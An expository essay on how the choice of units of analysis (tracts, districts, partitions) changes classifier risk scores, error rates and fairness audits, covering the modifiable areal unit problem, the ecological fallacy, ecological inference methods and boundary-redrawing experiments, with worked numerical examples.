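# How the choice of spatial and social units changes AI risk scores and hides their errors

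## What a unit of analysis is and where it enters a classifier

Governments, banks and aid agencies use statistical models to estimate which people or places face some risk or need. A bank may refuse a loan because of such an estimate, or a ministry may send money to a district. Somebody has to choose whether the model scores persons, households, census tracts, squares on a map or racial categories. Changing that choice can change people's scores and how they are treated, even if their incomes and addresses stay the same.

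Social scientists call an item on such a list a unit of analysis, meaning the thing that a researcher counts, scores or compares. Trochim, in *Unit of Analysis*, points out that the analysis determines the unit, whatever form the raw data take. When a researcher compares the test scores of pupils in two classrooms, the unit is the pupil. It becomes the classroom if the researcher compares the two classroom averages, even though each score in the file still belongs to a pupil. A single study can use several units.

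### Partitions, scale and zoning

Units that are areas usually come from a partition, which divides a region or population into units that do not overlap and leave nothing out. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) defines the geographic version as a set of polygonal cells, such as a uniform grid, that splits an area into disjoint regions. US census tracts, which hold roughly 4,000 people each, form a partition, as do the smaller block groups nested inside them. The racial categories on a form also partition a population if everyone ticks exactly one box.

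Dividing land into units does not determine which unit a person belongs to. Most work on fairness between places assigns each person to one location, typically their home. Lettich and colleagues object that people also spend time at work, in shops and in places of worship, so one person may belong to several units at once.

Mennis (2019), in *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, distinguishes two effects of changing how an area is divided into units. A scale effect is a change in a result caused by using larger or smaller units, such as tracts instead of block groups. A zoning effect is a change caused by moving the boundaries while keeping the number of units the same. Mennis illustrates zoning with a map of ten points divided into four units, which contain two, two, three and three points. With different boundaries, four units contain four, four, two and none of the same points. Geographers call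 the dependence of area results on scale and zoning the modifiable areal unit problem. *Spatial Fairness* (2024) gives gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for advantage, as an everyday example of the problem.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a rule, usually learned by a computer from past cases, that sorts cases into categories such as "poor" and "not poor". Many classifiers first produce a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is or how great a need is. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) writes this decision as d(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise, where x is the case's features, s(x) is its score and t is the threshold. When the case is a place, this yes-or-no decision is its designation.

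Two kinds of mistake follow. A false positive is a case that the classifier selects although the outcome or need is absent. A false negative is a case that it passes over although the outcome or need is present. The rates divide these mistakes by the people who could have suffered them:

- false positive rate = false positives ÷ everyone without the need
- false negative rate = false negatives ÷ everyone with the need

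Research on aid uses slightly different terms. In *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, the exclusion error is the same as the false negative rate. But the inclusion error is the share of recipients who are not poor, so its denominator differs from that of the false positive rate.

Arguments about fairness often involve two further properties, calibration and statistical parity. A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Statistical parity holds when the same share of every group receives the favourable decision. Checking parity requires knowing each person's decision, but not whether they were actually poor or creditworthy. Lettich and colleagues treat spatial fairness as statistical parity with location as the group. In their illustration, a lender approves 40% of the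 people who frequent a certain combination of areas and 60% of everyone else, and an assessor looks for this gap of 20 percentage points.

### Four blocks

A hypothetical town has 400 people, living in four blocks of 100 that together form a square. Each of the two western blocks has 80 poor residents and each of the two eastern blocks has 20, so 200 of the town's residents are poor. The council divides the town into districts and gives aid to everyone in any district where at least 60% of residents are poor. A district's risk score is the share of its residents who are poor. The council knows that share exactly, so neither measurement error nor a faulty model affects the result.

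| Partition | Poor share of each unit | Poor people reached | Others included | Poor people missed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and east | 80%, 20% | 160 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| North and south | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Whole town | 50% | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Four single blocks | 80%, 80%, 20%, 20% | 160 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 20% |

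Changing the two districts from west and east to north and south takes aid away from all 200 people in the west. This is a pure zoning effect, and its flip rate, the share of people whose designation changes, is 50%. The scale effect depends on where the new boundary falls, because smaller units help only when it separates people who differ. Splitting the town into west and east changes the outcome for half its residents, while splitting it into north and south changes nothing. Dividing the two districts further into four blocks makes no difference if they were west and east, but restores aid to 160 poor people if they were north and south.

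The threshold also matters. If the council lowers it from 60% to 50%, the northern and southern districts both qualify and all 400 residents get aid. The false negative rate then falls from 100% to zero, and the false positive rate rises from zero to 100%. The western and eastern districts keep their designations.

Checking calibration would not reveal any of this. Suppose each resident's score is the share of people in their district who are poor. With western and eastern districts, 200 people have a score of 0.8, and 160 of them (80%) are poor. With northern and southern districts, everyone has a score of 0.5, and half of them are poor. Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, as any score must be if it equals the true rate of its unit. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank could base its risk estimates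 on neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores would be calibrated, and the bank could still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. Checking statistical parity would not reveal the problem in the town either, because under northern and southern districts nobody receives aid, so every group has the same rate of aid.

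Now suppose the council chooses western and eastern districts and publishes a measure of its success that counts districts. The western district met the 60% rule and got aid, the eastern district fell short and got none, and the council reports two correct decisions out of two. That figure omits the 40 poor people in the east who got no aid, though a household survey could list them by name. A hidden harm is an error like this one, which falls on identifiable people but does not appear in the reported figure. With northern and southern districts, the council could again report two correct decisions out of two, this time with 200 poor people unaided.

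The way the council counts hides the harm. If it counted people, the same 40 would still go without aid, but the published false negative rate would be 20% and someone could ask who they were. The 40 don't prove that aid by district is a mistake, because to reach them the council would have to find out which individuals are poor, which would cost money and intrude on people's privacy.

### The five points of choice

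In the town, the score and the decision both used the same unit, the district. A machine-learning system can use units in more places. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) traces the harms of such systems to separate stages, from measuring data through building a model to evaluating and using it. Across these stages, designers choose a unit at five points: the input features, the labels, the training objective, the decision and the evaluation. They can choose a different unit at each point.

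A poverty map of Sri Lanka shows how much the units can differ. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) used mobile phone and satellite data to rank the country's 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, its smallest administrative areas, from poorest to richest.

The phone records used as input features were totals for each cell tower rather than for each division. The researchers approximated each tower's coverage by a polygon containing the points closest to it, then gave each division the mean, sum or mode of the values from the polygons that overlapped it. Towers are generally sparser in the countryside, so the phone data there are coarser, and two rural divisions under one tower can receive similar values even if their residents are very different. Divisions that differed most from their eight nearest neighbours had prediction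 errors 10.8% higher than those that differed least. Coarse inputs could produce that pattern, but Algama and colleagues did not establish the cause, and the overall association was weak.

To create the labels that the classifier learns to predict, the team combined household and demographic data from the 2012 census into one asset index per division. It marked a division as poor if the index fell below −3. This cut-off labelled 1,925 divisions (13.8%) as poor, all of them rural. Poor households live in Sri Lankan cities too, but the classifier had no urban example of poverty to learn from. Algama and colleagues also warn against treating an area's score as a label for its households, which would be an example of the ecological fallacy, inferring individual traits from group figures.

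The training objective is the quantity that a learning algorithm tries to make small, typically an average error:

(1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ the features and yᵢ the label of case i, and the unit is whatever i counts. If i runs over divisions, a division of 500 people and a division of 5,000 each add one term to the sum, so an algorithm can improve the average by getting more small places right, even if it gets large ones wrong. Designers can weight the terms by population, which brings the objective closer to a count of people. They also decide how many populations share one f. Suresh and Guttag use "aggregation bias" for the harm that arises when a single model covers groups whose features relate differently to the outcome. Their example is medicine, where patients of different genders can have similar underlying conditions that present and progress differently.

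At the decision stage, help can be allocated to individuals or to groups. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares individual-level allocation, which helps the worst-off people one at a time, with unit-level allocation, which helps everyone in the worst-off units until the budget runs out. If ρ is the share of a unit's residents who do not need help and there are k grants to give, unit-level allocation wastes at most k times the average ρ of the units it covers. Suppose the four-block council drops its 60% rule and pays for 200 grants. If it gives them to the western district, where ρ is 0.2, 40 grants go to people who are not poor. If its districts are instead north and south, ρ is 0.5 in both and 100 grants go to people who are not poor, the same number expected if the council chose residents at random.

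This affects when individual prediction is worth its cost. Using a simple mathematical model, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) found in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* that predictions about individuals beat unit averages only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high. Jacobsen and Kohli reach similar conclusions when the allocation must also protect privacy. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient of ρ across units, which is zero when all units have the same ρ. The coefficient is 0.3 for the western and eastern districts and 0 for the northern and southern ones, so whether the council appears to need individual data depends on where it drew the boundaries.

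The evaluation can introduce another unit. Algama and colleagues measured recall, the share of the truly poorest areas that the model also places among the poorest. Recall was 83% when they selected a quarter of the small divisions, 86% for the 25 poorest of the country's 331 larger administrative divisions, and 55% for the 100 poorest small divisions. These cut-offs select very different fractions of the country, so the differences in recall cannot be attributed to unit size alone. Researchers also choose a unit when they hold back places for testing. Recall was 87.0% when Algama and colleagues held back small divisions at random and 82.9% when they held back whole larger divisions. When they held back one province at a time, recall ranged from 94.4% in Western Province to 46.1% in Northern Province. All these figures count areas equally, and as Algama and colleagues note, such measures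 do not give the number of poor people reached.

Counting people does not remove the problem, because an evaluator must still decide which people to count together. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) observes that evaluations usually add up decisions about individuals as if they were independent, although refusing a loan to one member of a family can affect whether another repays. The evaluator must also choose which groups to compare. Suppose the four-block council keeps its 60% rule and its western and eastern districts, and an auditor compares the northern half of the town with the southern half. Each half has 100 poor residents, of whom 80 got aid, and 100 others, of whom 20 did. In both halves, the false negative rate is 20%, the false positive rate is 20%, and half of all residents received aid, so the auditor finds parity on all three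 measures. If the auditor instead compared west with east, using the same list of recipients, the false negative rate would be zero in the west and 100% in the east.

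## What theory shows about inference from areas to people

An agency that scores places usually wants to reach people, but it often has no data on individuals. Sociologists in the first half of the twentieth century had the same problem. They wanted to know who broke the law or who voted for which president, but they had only rates for tracts, counties or states, so they correlated those rates and drew conclusions about individuals. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) lists more than a dozen such studies and argues that the practice has no sound basis.

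### Robinson's correlations

Robinson used 1930 US census data on the 97 million people aged ten and over. Among immigrants, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when two properties tend to occur together. For these people, the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118, which matches the counts printed in the paper. But the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterates was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across the Census Bureau's nine larger divisions. Immigrants had mostly settled in states where few natives were illiterate, so the state figures alone would wrongly suggest that immigrants were more literate than natives.

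Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had calculated the state figure from the wrong data, and that the correct value is −0.46. The sign doesn't change, so the argument still holds.

In Robinson's other example, the correlations for areas have the right sign but are too large. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for persons, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for divisions. In both examples the correlation moves further from zero as the areas get larger, which is a scale effect. Robinson credits Gehlke and Biehl with noticing the same tendency in census tracts in 1934. The gap between group and individual correlations can be wider still. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a 2025 commentary on a study that used county figures, presents an invented dataset in which group averages correlate at 0.998 and individuals at −0.072.

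Robinson made the problem famous, but the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had warned of it in 1939, as the blog post *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) points out. Hanan Selvin named it the "ecological fallacy" in 1958.

### Correlation between areas and within them

Some algebra explains how the sign can change. Let xᵢ be 1 if person i is an immigrant and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person is illiterate and 0 if not. Write x̄ for the average of x over everyone and x̄ₐ for its average in the person's own area. Each person's distance from the overall average then has two parts:

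xᵢ − x̄ = (x̄ₐ − x̄) + (xᵢ − x̄ₐ)

The same holds for y. The covariance of x and y is the average, over all people, of (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ). Multiplying out the two parts gives four products. Two of them mix an area's distance from the overall average with a person's distance from the area average, and these cancel, because distances from an area's own average add up to zero within that area. What remains is:

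total covariance = between-area covariance + within-area covariance

The between-area part is the average of (x̄ₐ − x̄)(ȳₐ − ȳ), and the within-area part is the average of (xᵢ − x̄ₐ)(yᵢ − ȳₐ). Dividing by the standard deviations of x and y turns this into Robinson's relation between correlations:

r = a·b·r(between) + √(1 − a²)·√(1 − b²)·r(within)

Here a² is the share of the variance in x that lies between areas, and b² is the same share for y. Robinson describes r(within) as an average of the separate correlations inside each area. For the equation to hold exactly, r(within) must be the within-area covariance divided by the product of the within-area standard deviations, each pooled over all areas.

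A table of state percentages contains only the between-area part, and the sign of that part does not determine the sign of the within-area part. Suppose a country has two regions, North and South, with 1,000 people each, and consider two versions of the South.

| | North | South with adequate schools | South with poor schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Illiterate immigrants | 40 (10%) | 15 (15%) | 35 (35%) |
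| Natives | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Illiterate natives | 30 (5%) | 90 (10%) | 270 (30%) |
| Illiteracy in the region | 7% | 10.5% | 30.5% |

In every column, illiteracy is five percentage points higher among immigrants than among natives. The within-area covariance is therefore positive, at 0.00825 with either version of the South. The between-area covariance is negative because the North has more immigrants and less illiteracy. With adequate schools in the South, it is −0.002625, so the total is +0.005625. Across the whole country, 11% of immigrants and 8% of natives are illiterate, so only the comparison of regions misleads. In Robinson's census figures, too, the total was positive and the between-area part negative, so the within-area part must have been positive.

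With poor schools in the South, the between-area covariance falls to −0.017625 and the total to −0.009375. Nationally, 15% of immigrants and 20% of natives are now illiterate, although immigrants have the higher illiteracy rate in both regions. This is Simpson's paradox, which Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, define as a relationship within groups that reverses when the groups are combined. They cite the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's view that it is not a real paradox but the result of overlooking a confounder, which here is the quality of schools. A researcher with records on every individual would still be misled if they ignored where those individuals lived.

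Robinson also used the equation to explain why area correlations tend to be large. The coefficient for areas can equal the coefficient for people only if the correlation within areas is at least as strong as the correlation in the whole population. Robinson thought this almost never happened, because people in the same area tend to resemble each other, but that is an empirical claim that the algebra does not guarantee. When small areas merge into larger ones, a and b shrink, because more of the variation now lies inside the areas. The area coefficient is r minus the within-area term, all divided by a·b, so a smaller divisor usually makes it larger.

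### What area totals can still establish

Totals do rule some things out. In a given unit, let x be the share of residents who belong to a group, T the overall rate of some outcome, g the rate in the group and h the rate among everyone else. Then

T = x·g + (1 − x)·h

A researcher with area data knows T and x but not g or h. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis pointed out in 1953 that T and x still limit g, which must lie between max(0, (T − (1 − x)) / x) and min(1, T / x).

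Robinson's tables can be used to test these bounds because they give both the totals and the true rates. New England had 6,702,000 people aged ten and over in 1930, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. At most 76,000 of the illiterate people could have been Black, so at least 168,000 were white, which puts white illiteracy between 2.5% and 3.7%. The true figure was 3.6%. For Black residents, the same totals allow any rate from zero to 100%, and the true figure was 5.3%. The bounds are narrow for a group that makes up most of a unit and can be useless for a small minority. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, give the opposite case, an electoral precinct where 88% of adults were Black and 19% of all adults voted. Black turnout there must have been between about 8% and 22%, but white turnout could have been anywhere from zero to 100%.

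An auditor studying how a decision affected a minority spread thinly over many tracts will therefore learn little from bounds and has to add assumptions. The oldest method is the regression Leo Goodman formalised in 1953. The researcher plots T against x for all units, fits a straight line, and reads off its height at x = 1, where a unit would contain only members of the group. This gives the group's rate if the rates for the group and for everyone else don't vary with the group's share of the unit or with the unit's size.

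The assumption can fail badly. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give an example from the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. Counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes in South Carolina but more in North Carolina, so a Goodman line for North Carolina would suggest that Black voters favoured a candidate who opposed their civil rights. A survey at the time found that 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states had chosen Wallace. The line sloped upwards because white North Carolinians were more likely to vote for him where they had more Black neighbours. Goodman's method can also give impossible answers. A line fitted to the 2020 results in part of Wisconsin implies that 102% of Donald Trump's voters supported the Republican candidate for Congress.

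Gary King's 1997 method combines the regression with the bounds. The equation for T confines each unit's pair of unknown rates, g and h, to a known line segment. King assumes that the pairs from all units form a single cluster with a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at zero and one, and uses the cluster to estimate where on its segment each unit lies. The method can't give impossible answers, and it gives an estimate for every unit as well as for the whole district. It also assumes that, once x is known, the values of T in different units are unrelated on average. King and colleagues say that realistic violations of this assumption do little harm. They say that by far the most critical assumption is that x is independent of g and h.

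This assumption made Goodman's line fail in North Carolina, and Kuriwaki and McCartan object mainly that King's basic model still relies on it. King and colleagues had pointed out in 2004 that the assumptions hardly matter where the bounds are narrow, and had described an extended version of the model that lets g and h vary with other measured features of the unit. But the researcher has to know which features to include and cannot confirm the choice from the area data. Including them also makes estimation harder. For example, the share of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860 might account for white support for Wallace, but it follows the Black share of the population so closely that including it would leave little variation to estimate from.

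Kuriwaki and McCartan tested the methods on data where the true answer was known. North Carolina's public voter file records the race and party of 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. In that file, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. A newer regression that accounted for education, income, age, population density and distance from a city reduced the error by only six points. All four methods exaggerated the gap because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than those in mixed ones, and the heavily Black precincts have the most influence on the fitted line. In a second test, on 63 congressional districts, the methods tended to underestimate how many people voted for different parties for president and Congress. The methods correctly detected that Black and white voters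 differed, but their estimates of the difference were too inaccurate for an audit of error rates, which depends on its size.

A more cautious approach gives a range instead of a single answer. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, let g and h each rise or fall in a straight line with x. That makes the average of T a curve in x and x². The data can determine the curve's three coefficients, but the two lines have four unknowns, so one remains free. The Duncan-Davis bounds limit its value. If T were 10% in every precinct, for example, the slope of h could only lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The 2019 journal version, under the same title, tested the method on 8,430 datasets with known answers. For the 88% of real datasets that passed a screening rule, the method narrowed the Duncan-Davis bounds by about 44% on average, and the narrower bounds still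 contained the truth about 99% of the time. The method relies on the straight lines being roughly right.

Another option is to assume that every group in a unit has the same rate, so that g = h = T. Statisticians call this the neighbourhood model. Anyone who compares groups using a score that gives each resident their area's value makes the same assumption. Adopting the model also means choosing a scale because, as Kuriwaki and McCartan note, if the assumption is true of precincts, it generally cannot be true of counties as well. Suppose a county has one rich precinct and one poor precinct, with different mixes of groups. Even if the groups do not differ within either precinct, they will differ in the county as a whole.

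### When the cause acts on the area

Robinson's census figures give reason to doubt that only data on individuals can be trusted, though his readers often drew that lesson. Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, reanalysed the figures with a multilevel model, which estimates the influence of individual traits and of the surrounding state together. The model predicted the log odds of illiteracy from whether a person was a native white, a foreign-born white or Black, and whether their state had laws segregating its schools.

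The mix of people in each state could not explain the large differences in illiteracy between states. The links between illiteracy and race or birthplace weakened considerably once the model accounted for state. Segregation laws were strongly associated with illiteracy, most strongly for Black residents. Some of the apparent differences between groups of people in Robinson's national table were therefore differences between places. Subramanian and colleagues call ignoring such influences the individualistic fallacy. Their study is observational, and states with segregated schools differed from the others in many ways, but a law applies to a whole state, and data on individuals alone could not reveal its effect.

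Loney and Nagelkerke defend using area data even to learn what harms individuals. They rely on instrumental variables. An instrumental variable changes a person's exposure to a possible cause, affects the outcome only through that exposure, and shares no unmeasured causes with the outcome. The level of soot in a city's air can meet these conditions. It varies from day to day for reasons unrelated to anyone's health, it changes what residents breathe, and researchers can compare the same population on clean and dirty days. Comparing individuals may be worse, because people who breathe more soot may also smoke more or do harder jobs.

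A higher level in the area must also not lower anyone's exposure. This condition would fail if people stayed indoors so much on dirty days that they breathed less soot than usual. Comparisons between regions are also weaker than comparisons over time, since people with asthma may avoid living in polluted places. Laws can be flawed instruments too. Australia's compulsory cycle helmet law appears to have discouraged many children from cycling, so it could change the number of injuries even if helmets protected no one. This makes the law a weaker test of whether helmets prevent injuries, although it is unlikely to make riders more careful.

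Loney and Nagelkerke also separate errors of size from errors of direction. The correlation between average income and average health spending across towns will be stronger or weaker than the correlation between income and spending across people, but it will have the right direction if the link between people fully explains the link between towns. Knowing the direction may be enough for someone looking for causes, but it is not enough for a council that has to set a threshold. Multilevel models have not resolved the problem in practice. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*, a 2023 review, reports deep scepticism about area measures in clinical research and finds that many papers using multilevel models still list the ecological fallacy among their limitations.

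### The least possible cost of a designation

A risk score has to sort people, not explain why they are poor or ill, and theory gives a firmer result about sorting. Suppose a unit has n residents, a share p of them need help, and the council must treat them all alike. If the council helps everyone in the unit, it helps n(1 − p) people who do not need it. If it helps no one, it leaves np people in need without help. Unless p is zero or one, both numbers are above zero, so the council misclassifies someone whatever it does.

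Let each person helped unnecessarily cost c, and each person missed cost m. The least possible cost per resident is then

L(p) = min{c(1 − p), m·p}

Designation does less harm on average when p is above c / (c + m). If both mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 50%. A 60% rule like the one in the four-block town makes sense if giving someone unnecessary help is one and a half times as bad as missing someone who needs it.

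The graph of L rises in a straight line from zero up to the threshold and then falls in a straight line back to zero. A function of this shape is concave, which means that its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. To prove it, suppose that p = λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂, with λ between zero and one. The cost of designating is a straight-line function of p, so

c(1 − p) = λ·c(1 − p₁) + (1 − λ)·c(1 − p₂) ≥ λL(p₁) + (1 − λ)L(p₂)

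The inequality holds because L is never larger than the loss from designating. The same reasoning applies to m·p, the loss from not designating. L(p) is the smaller of the two losses, so it is also at least λL(p₁) + (1 − λ)L(p₂).

Now split the unit into parts with n₁ and n₂ residents and rates p₁ and p₂. The overall rate p is their average weighted by population, so λ = n₁/n, and multiplying by n gives

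n·L(p) ≥ n₁·L(p₁) + n₂·L(p₂)

When the council knows the rates exactly, splitting a unit never raises the least possible cost, because the council can still give both parts the decision it would have given the whole. Splitting lowers that cost only if the best decision differs between the parts.

Splitting an area into smaller units can reduce the total number of errors while shifting them onto people who are worse placed to bear them. For example, a council might treat 1,000 people, 600 of whom need help, as one unit, and count giving unneeded help and missing someone in need as equally bad. If it designates the whole unit for help, it misclassifies the 400 people who don't need it. If it then splits the unit into a part with 400 residents, 360 of them in need, and a part with 600 residents, 240 of them in need, it makes the fewest errors by designating only the smaller part. This misclassifies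 280 people instead of 400, but 240 of them are people in need who lose their help, so the false negative rate rises from zero to 40%.

The result also applies only when one partition is nested inside the other, as block groups are inside tracts. It cannot rank two partitions whose boundaries cross, so it doesn't cover most zoning effects. It also requires a threshold that reflects how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose both kinds are equally serious, which implies a threshold of 50%, but the council designates every unit above 30%. In a unit where 25% of people need help, it designates nobody and misclassifies 25% of residents. If it splits the unit into equal halves with rates of 35% and 15%, it designates the first half and misclassifies 40% of residents overall.

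In practice a council has to estimate the rates, and then the guarantee disappears. Its decision depends on the estimate, while the cost depends on the true rate. The expected cost per resident becomes

L(p) + (chance of the wrong decision) × |c(1 − p) − m·p|

Smaller units usually have less data, which makes a wrong decision more likely. Suppose a district has 100,000 people, 40% of residents in every part need help, and both kinds of error count equally. The council surveys 100 residents at random and designates the district if more than half of them are in need. It wrongly designates the district about 1.7% of the time, and the expected number of people misclassified is about 40,300. If the council instead divides the district into 20 equal parts and surveys five residents in each, it wrongly designates a part about 32% of the time, and the expected number rises to about 46,300. Because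 the parts do not differ, the split only adds noise. Where parts do differ, the gain from treating them separately may outweigh the noise, but neither effect is always larger.

### The area that affects a person

All these results depend on assigning each person to one area, usually where they live, which may not be the area that affects them. The geographer Mei-Po Kwan named this the uncertain geographic context problem in 2012. It differs from the modifiable areal unit problem, in which results depend on how boundaries are drawn, even if nobody leaves home. Agreeing on the best boundaries around homes would not solve Kwan's problem.

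Two neighbours live in a district where the air contains 10 micrograms of soot per cubic metre. One works from home, and the other spends a third of the time at a factory in a district where the level is 40. A person's average exposure is the average of the levels in the areas they visit, weighted by the share of time spent in each. That is 10 for the first neighbour and (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 40) = 20 for the second, but a map of home districts gives both a score of 10. The right period can be as uncertain as the right place, because a disease that takes decades to develop may depend more on exposure at an old address than at the present one.

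Smaller home areas do not help with this. If the harm happens at the factory and the workers' homes are spread evenly across the town, every tract and block group will contain about the same share of people at risk. Splitting the tracts gains nothing, by the least-cost result, when the rates in the parts are equal, however accurately the council measures them. Units based on workplaces would separate the people at risk from the rest. But a council that only compared partitions of home addresses would see scores that hardly changed, and could mistake that for evidence that its choice of units did not matter.

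## Experiments that redraw the boundaries

Algebra shows that results from area data can depend on the boundaries, but not how large the effect is in a real city or election. To measure it, researchers keep the underlying records fixed, redraw the boundaries and repeat the calculation. Any difference in the result must then come from the new boundaries. Social scientists first did this with correlations, and computer scientists later did it with classifier errors.

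### Regrouping census areas

In 1934 the sociologists C. E. Gehlke and Katherine Biehl correlated juvenile delinquency with rents across 252 census tracts in Cleveland. They then merged neighbouring tracts into larger areas in steps, ending with 25, and recalculated the correlation each time. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter on such experiments, reports that the coefficient strengthened steadily from −0.502 to −0.763. In a second series it weakened before strengthening again, and ended at −0.621.

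In 1979 Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor also tested what happens when the boundaries change but the number of areas stays the same. Across Iowa's 99 counties, the correlation between the Republican share of the 1968 vote and the share of older residents was 0.35. They merged the counties into six zones in several ready-made ways, including congressional districts proposed by each party, and got correlations from 0.27 to 0.86. They also had a computer draw thousands of random maps by picking a few counties as starting points, then adding random neighbouring counties to the zones until none was left.

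Anyone can repeat the exercise with public data. The county-level correlation between the 1968 Republican presidential vote and the share of residents over 60 in 1970 is 0.22. Across 1,000 random maps with six zones, it ranges from −0.36 to 0.99, and with 48 zones, from 0.04 to 0.50. Someone searching for a convenient map could obtain the extremes. An arbitrary choice would usually have a milder effect, since the six-zone correlations average 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.22. Some of the spread arises because any correlation calculated from six points is unstable.

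Merging areas removes the variation inside each new area, and how much this changes a correlation depends on how similar neighbouring areas are. The thesis chapter tested this on 400 invented regions, merging them at random 1,000 times for each dataset. The correlation changed little when both variables were equally clustered and neighbouring regions had similar values, but it varied much more when neighbours differed. Moving a boundary within a uniform district swaps similar people, so the averages on both sides stay about the same.

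Regression estimates the effects of several variables at once, so a new map that changes how one variable relates to another can change every coefficient in the model, including those of variables measured in some other way. In 1991 Stewart Fotheringham and David Wong repeatedly regrouped census areas around Buffalo, New York, and refitted their models each time. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, cite this study among those in which the results of linear and logistic regressions changed "in wildly unpredictable ways".

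More recent experiments with real data found changes that were large but more orderly. Tuson, Yap and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating geography into a new generalized theoretical and statistical framework*, redrew the areas of Perth, London and the US state of Georgia at many sizes and refitted each regression on every new map. The largest estimate exceeded the smallest by 20% for the link between income and the Black share of the population in Georgia, and by 45% for crime and deprivation in London. In Perth, the gap was 56% for mental health emergencies and social disadvantage, and 113% for age and chronic illness among former hospital patients. None of the four effects changed direction, and their sizes followed a curve as the areas grew.

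The problem got its name in 1979, 45 years after Gehlke and Biehl's experiment. The delay was partly due to researchers not reading work from other disciplines. In 1961, three American sociologists published *Statistical Geography*, a book about the problems of area data, but Johnston (2019) found that geographers paid it very little attention. In a 1984 monograph quoted in Altaweel's *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem and GIS*, Openshaw called the areas in many studies "arbitrary, modifiable, and subject to the whims and fancies" of the researcher. Even so, a review cited by Tuson and colleagues found that only about 1% of publications using area data acknowledged the problem.

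The choice of units can change even a simple average. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, Wong (2004) gives the non-white share of the population of Washington, D.C., as 69.2% for the whole city, but the unweighted average is 72.4% across tracts, 71.8% across block groups and 56.1% across ZIP codes (postal areas). Weighting each unit by its population would give 69.2% every time. A classifier's average accuracy across districts can be skewed in the same way if it is calculated without such weights.

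### Published findings and designations

Lee and colleagues reviewed five years of articles in two leading political science journals to see how much published work might depend on the choice of areas. Of 472 articles, 238 used areas as units, and the reviewers could name a plausible alternative for 112 of those. Only 14 articles included a test of their findings on another map. A finding might still hold with different areas, so the review shows how many articles are exposed to the problem, not how many are wrong.

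Lee and colleagues then reanalysed a study that linked local support for Brexit to import competition and immigration. They replaced its regions with larger ones commonly used in other research. In some models, the link with imports was no longer statistically significant, and regions with more immigrant arrivals were less supportive of Brexit. Using fewer regions makes estimates less precise, so the first change may not mean that the relationship differs. Lower precision is a weaker explanation for the second, because the negative link with immigrant arrivals was statistically significant.

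Another of their examples is weaker than it looks. Across US states, the correlation between population density and the Democratic vote in congressional districts ranges from nearly −1 in Idaho to nearly +1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. But Idaho has only two districts, and a straight line passes through any two points. The county-level differences between states are better evidence, since most states have dozens of counties.

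They also simulated a grid of 10,000 cells with random values, merged the cells into blocks of 4 to 100, and shifted the block boundaries east or south one cell at a time. In 80 comparisons between differently placed boundaries, they checked whether a variable was statistically significant on one map but not the other. When all values were equally likely, the maps disagreed in 8 comparisons, or 10%. This is about what chance alone would produce, because a test at the 5% level finds an effect in 5% of cases where none exists, so two independent tests disagree 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. When some values were more common than others, the maps disagreed in 28 comparisons, or 35%, which this kind of chance cannot explain.

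The maps of Tuson and colleagues are closer to a risk score, because they use rates to label zones. For Perth, the researchers drew 100 different maps, each merging small areas of about 430 people into zones of about 10,000. They labelled a zone high-rate if its residents went to hospital emergency departments with mental health problems significantly more often than average. A small area inside a high-rate zone on one map had, on average, a 65% chance of being inside one on another map. The figure was also 65% for high-crime zones in London, and 74% for low-income zones in Georgia.

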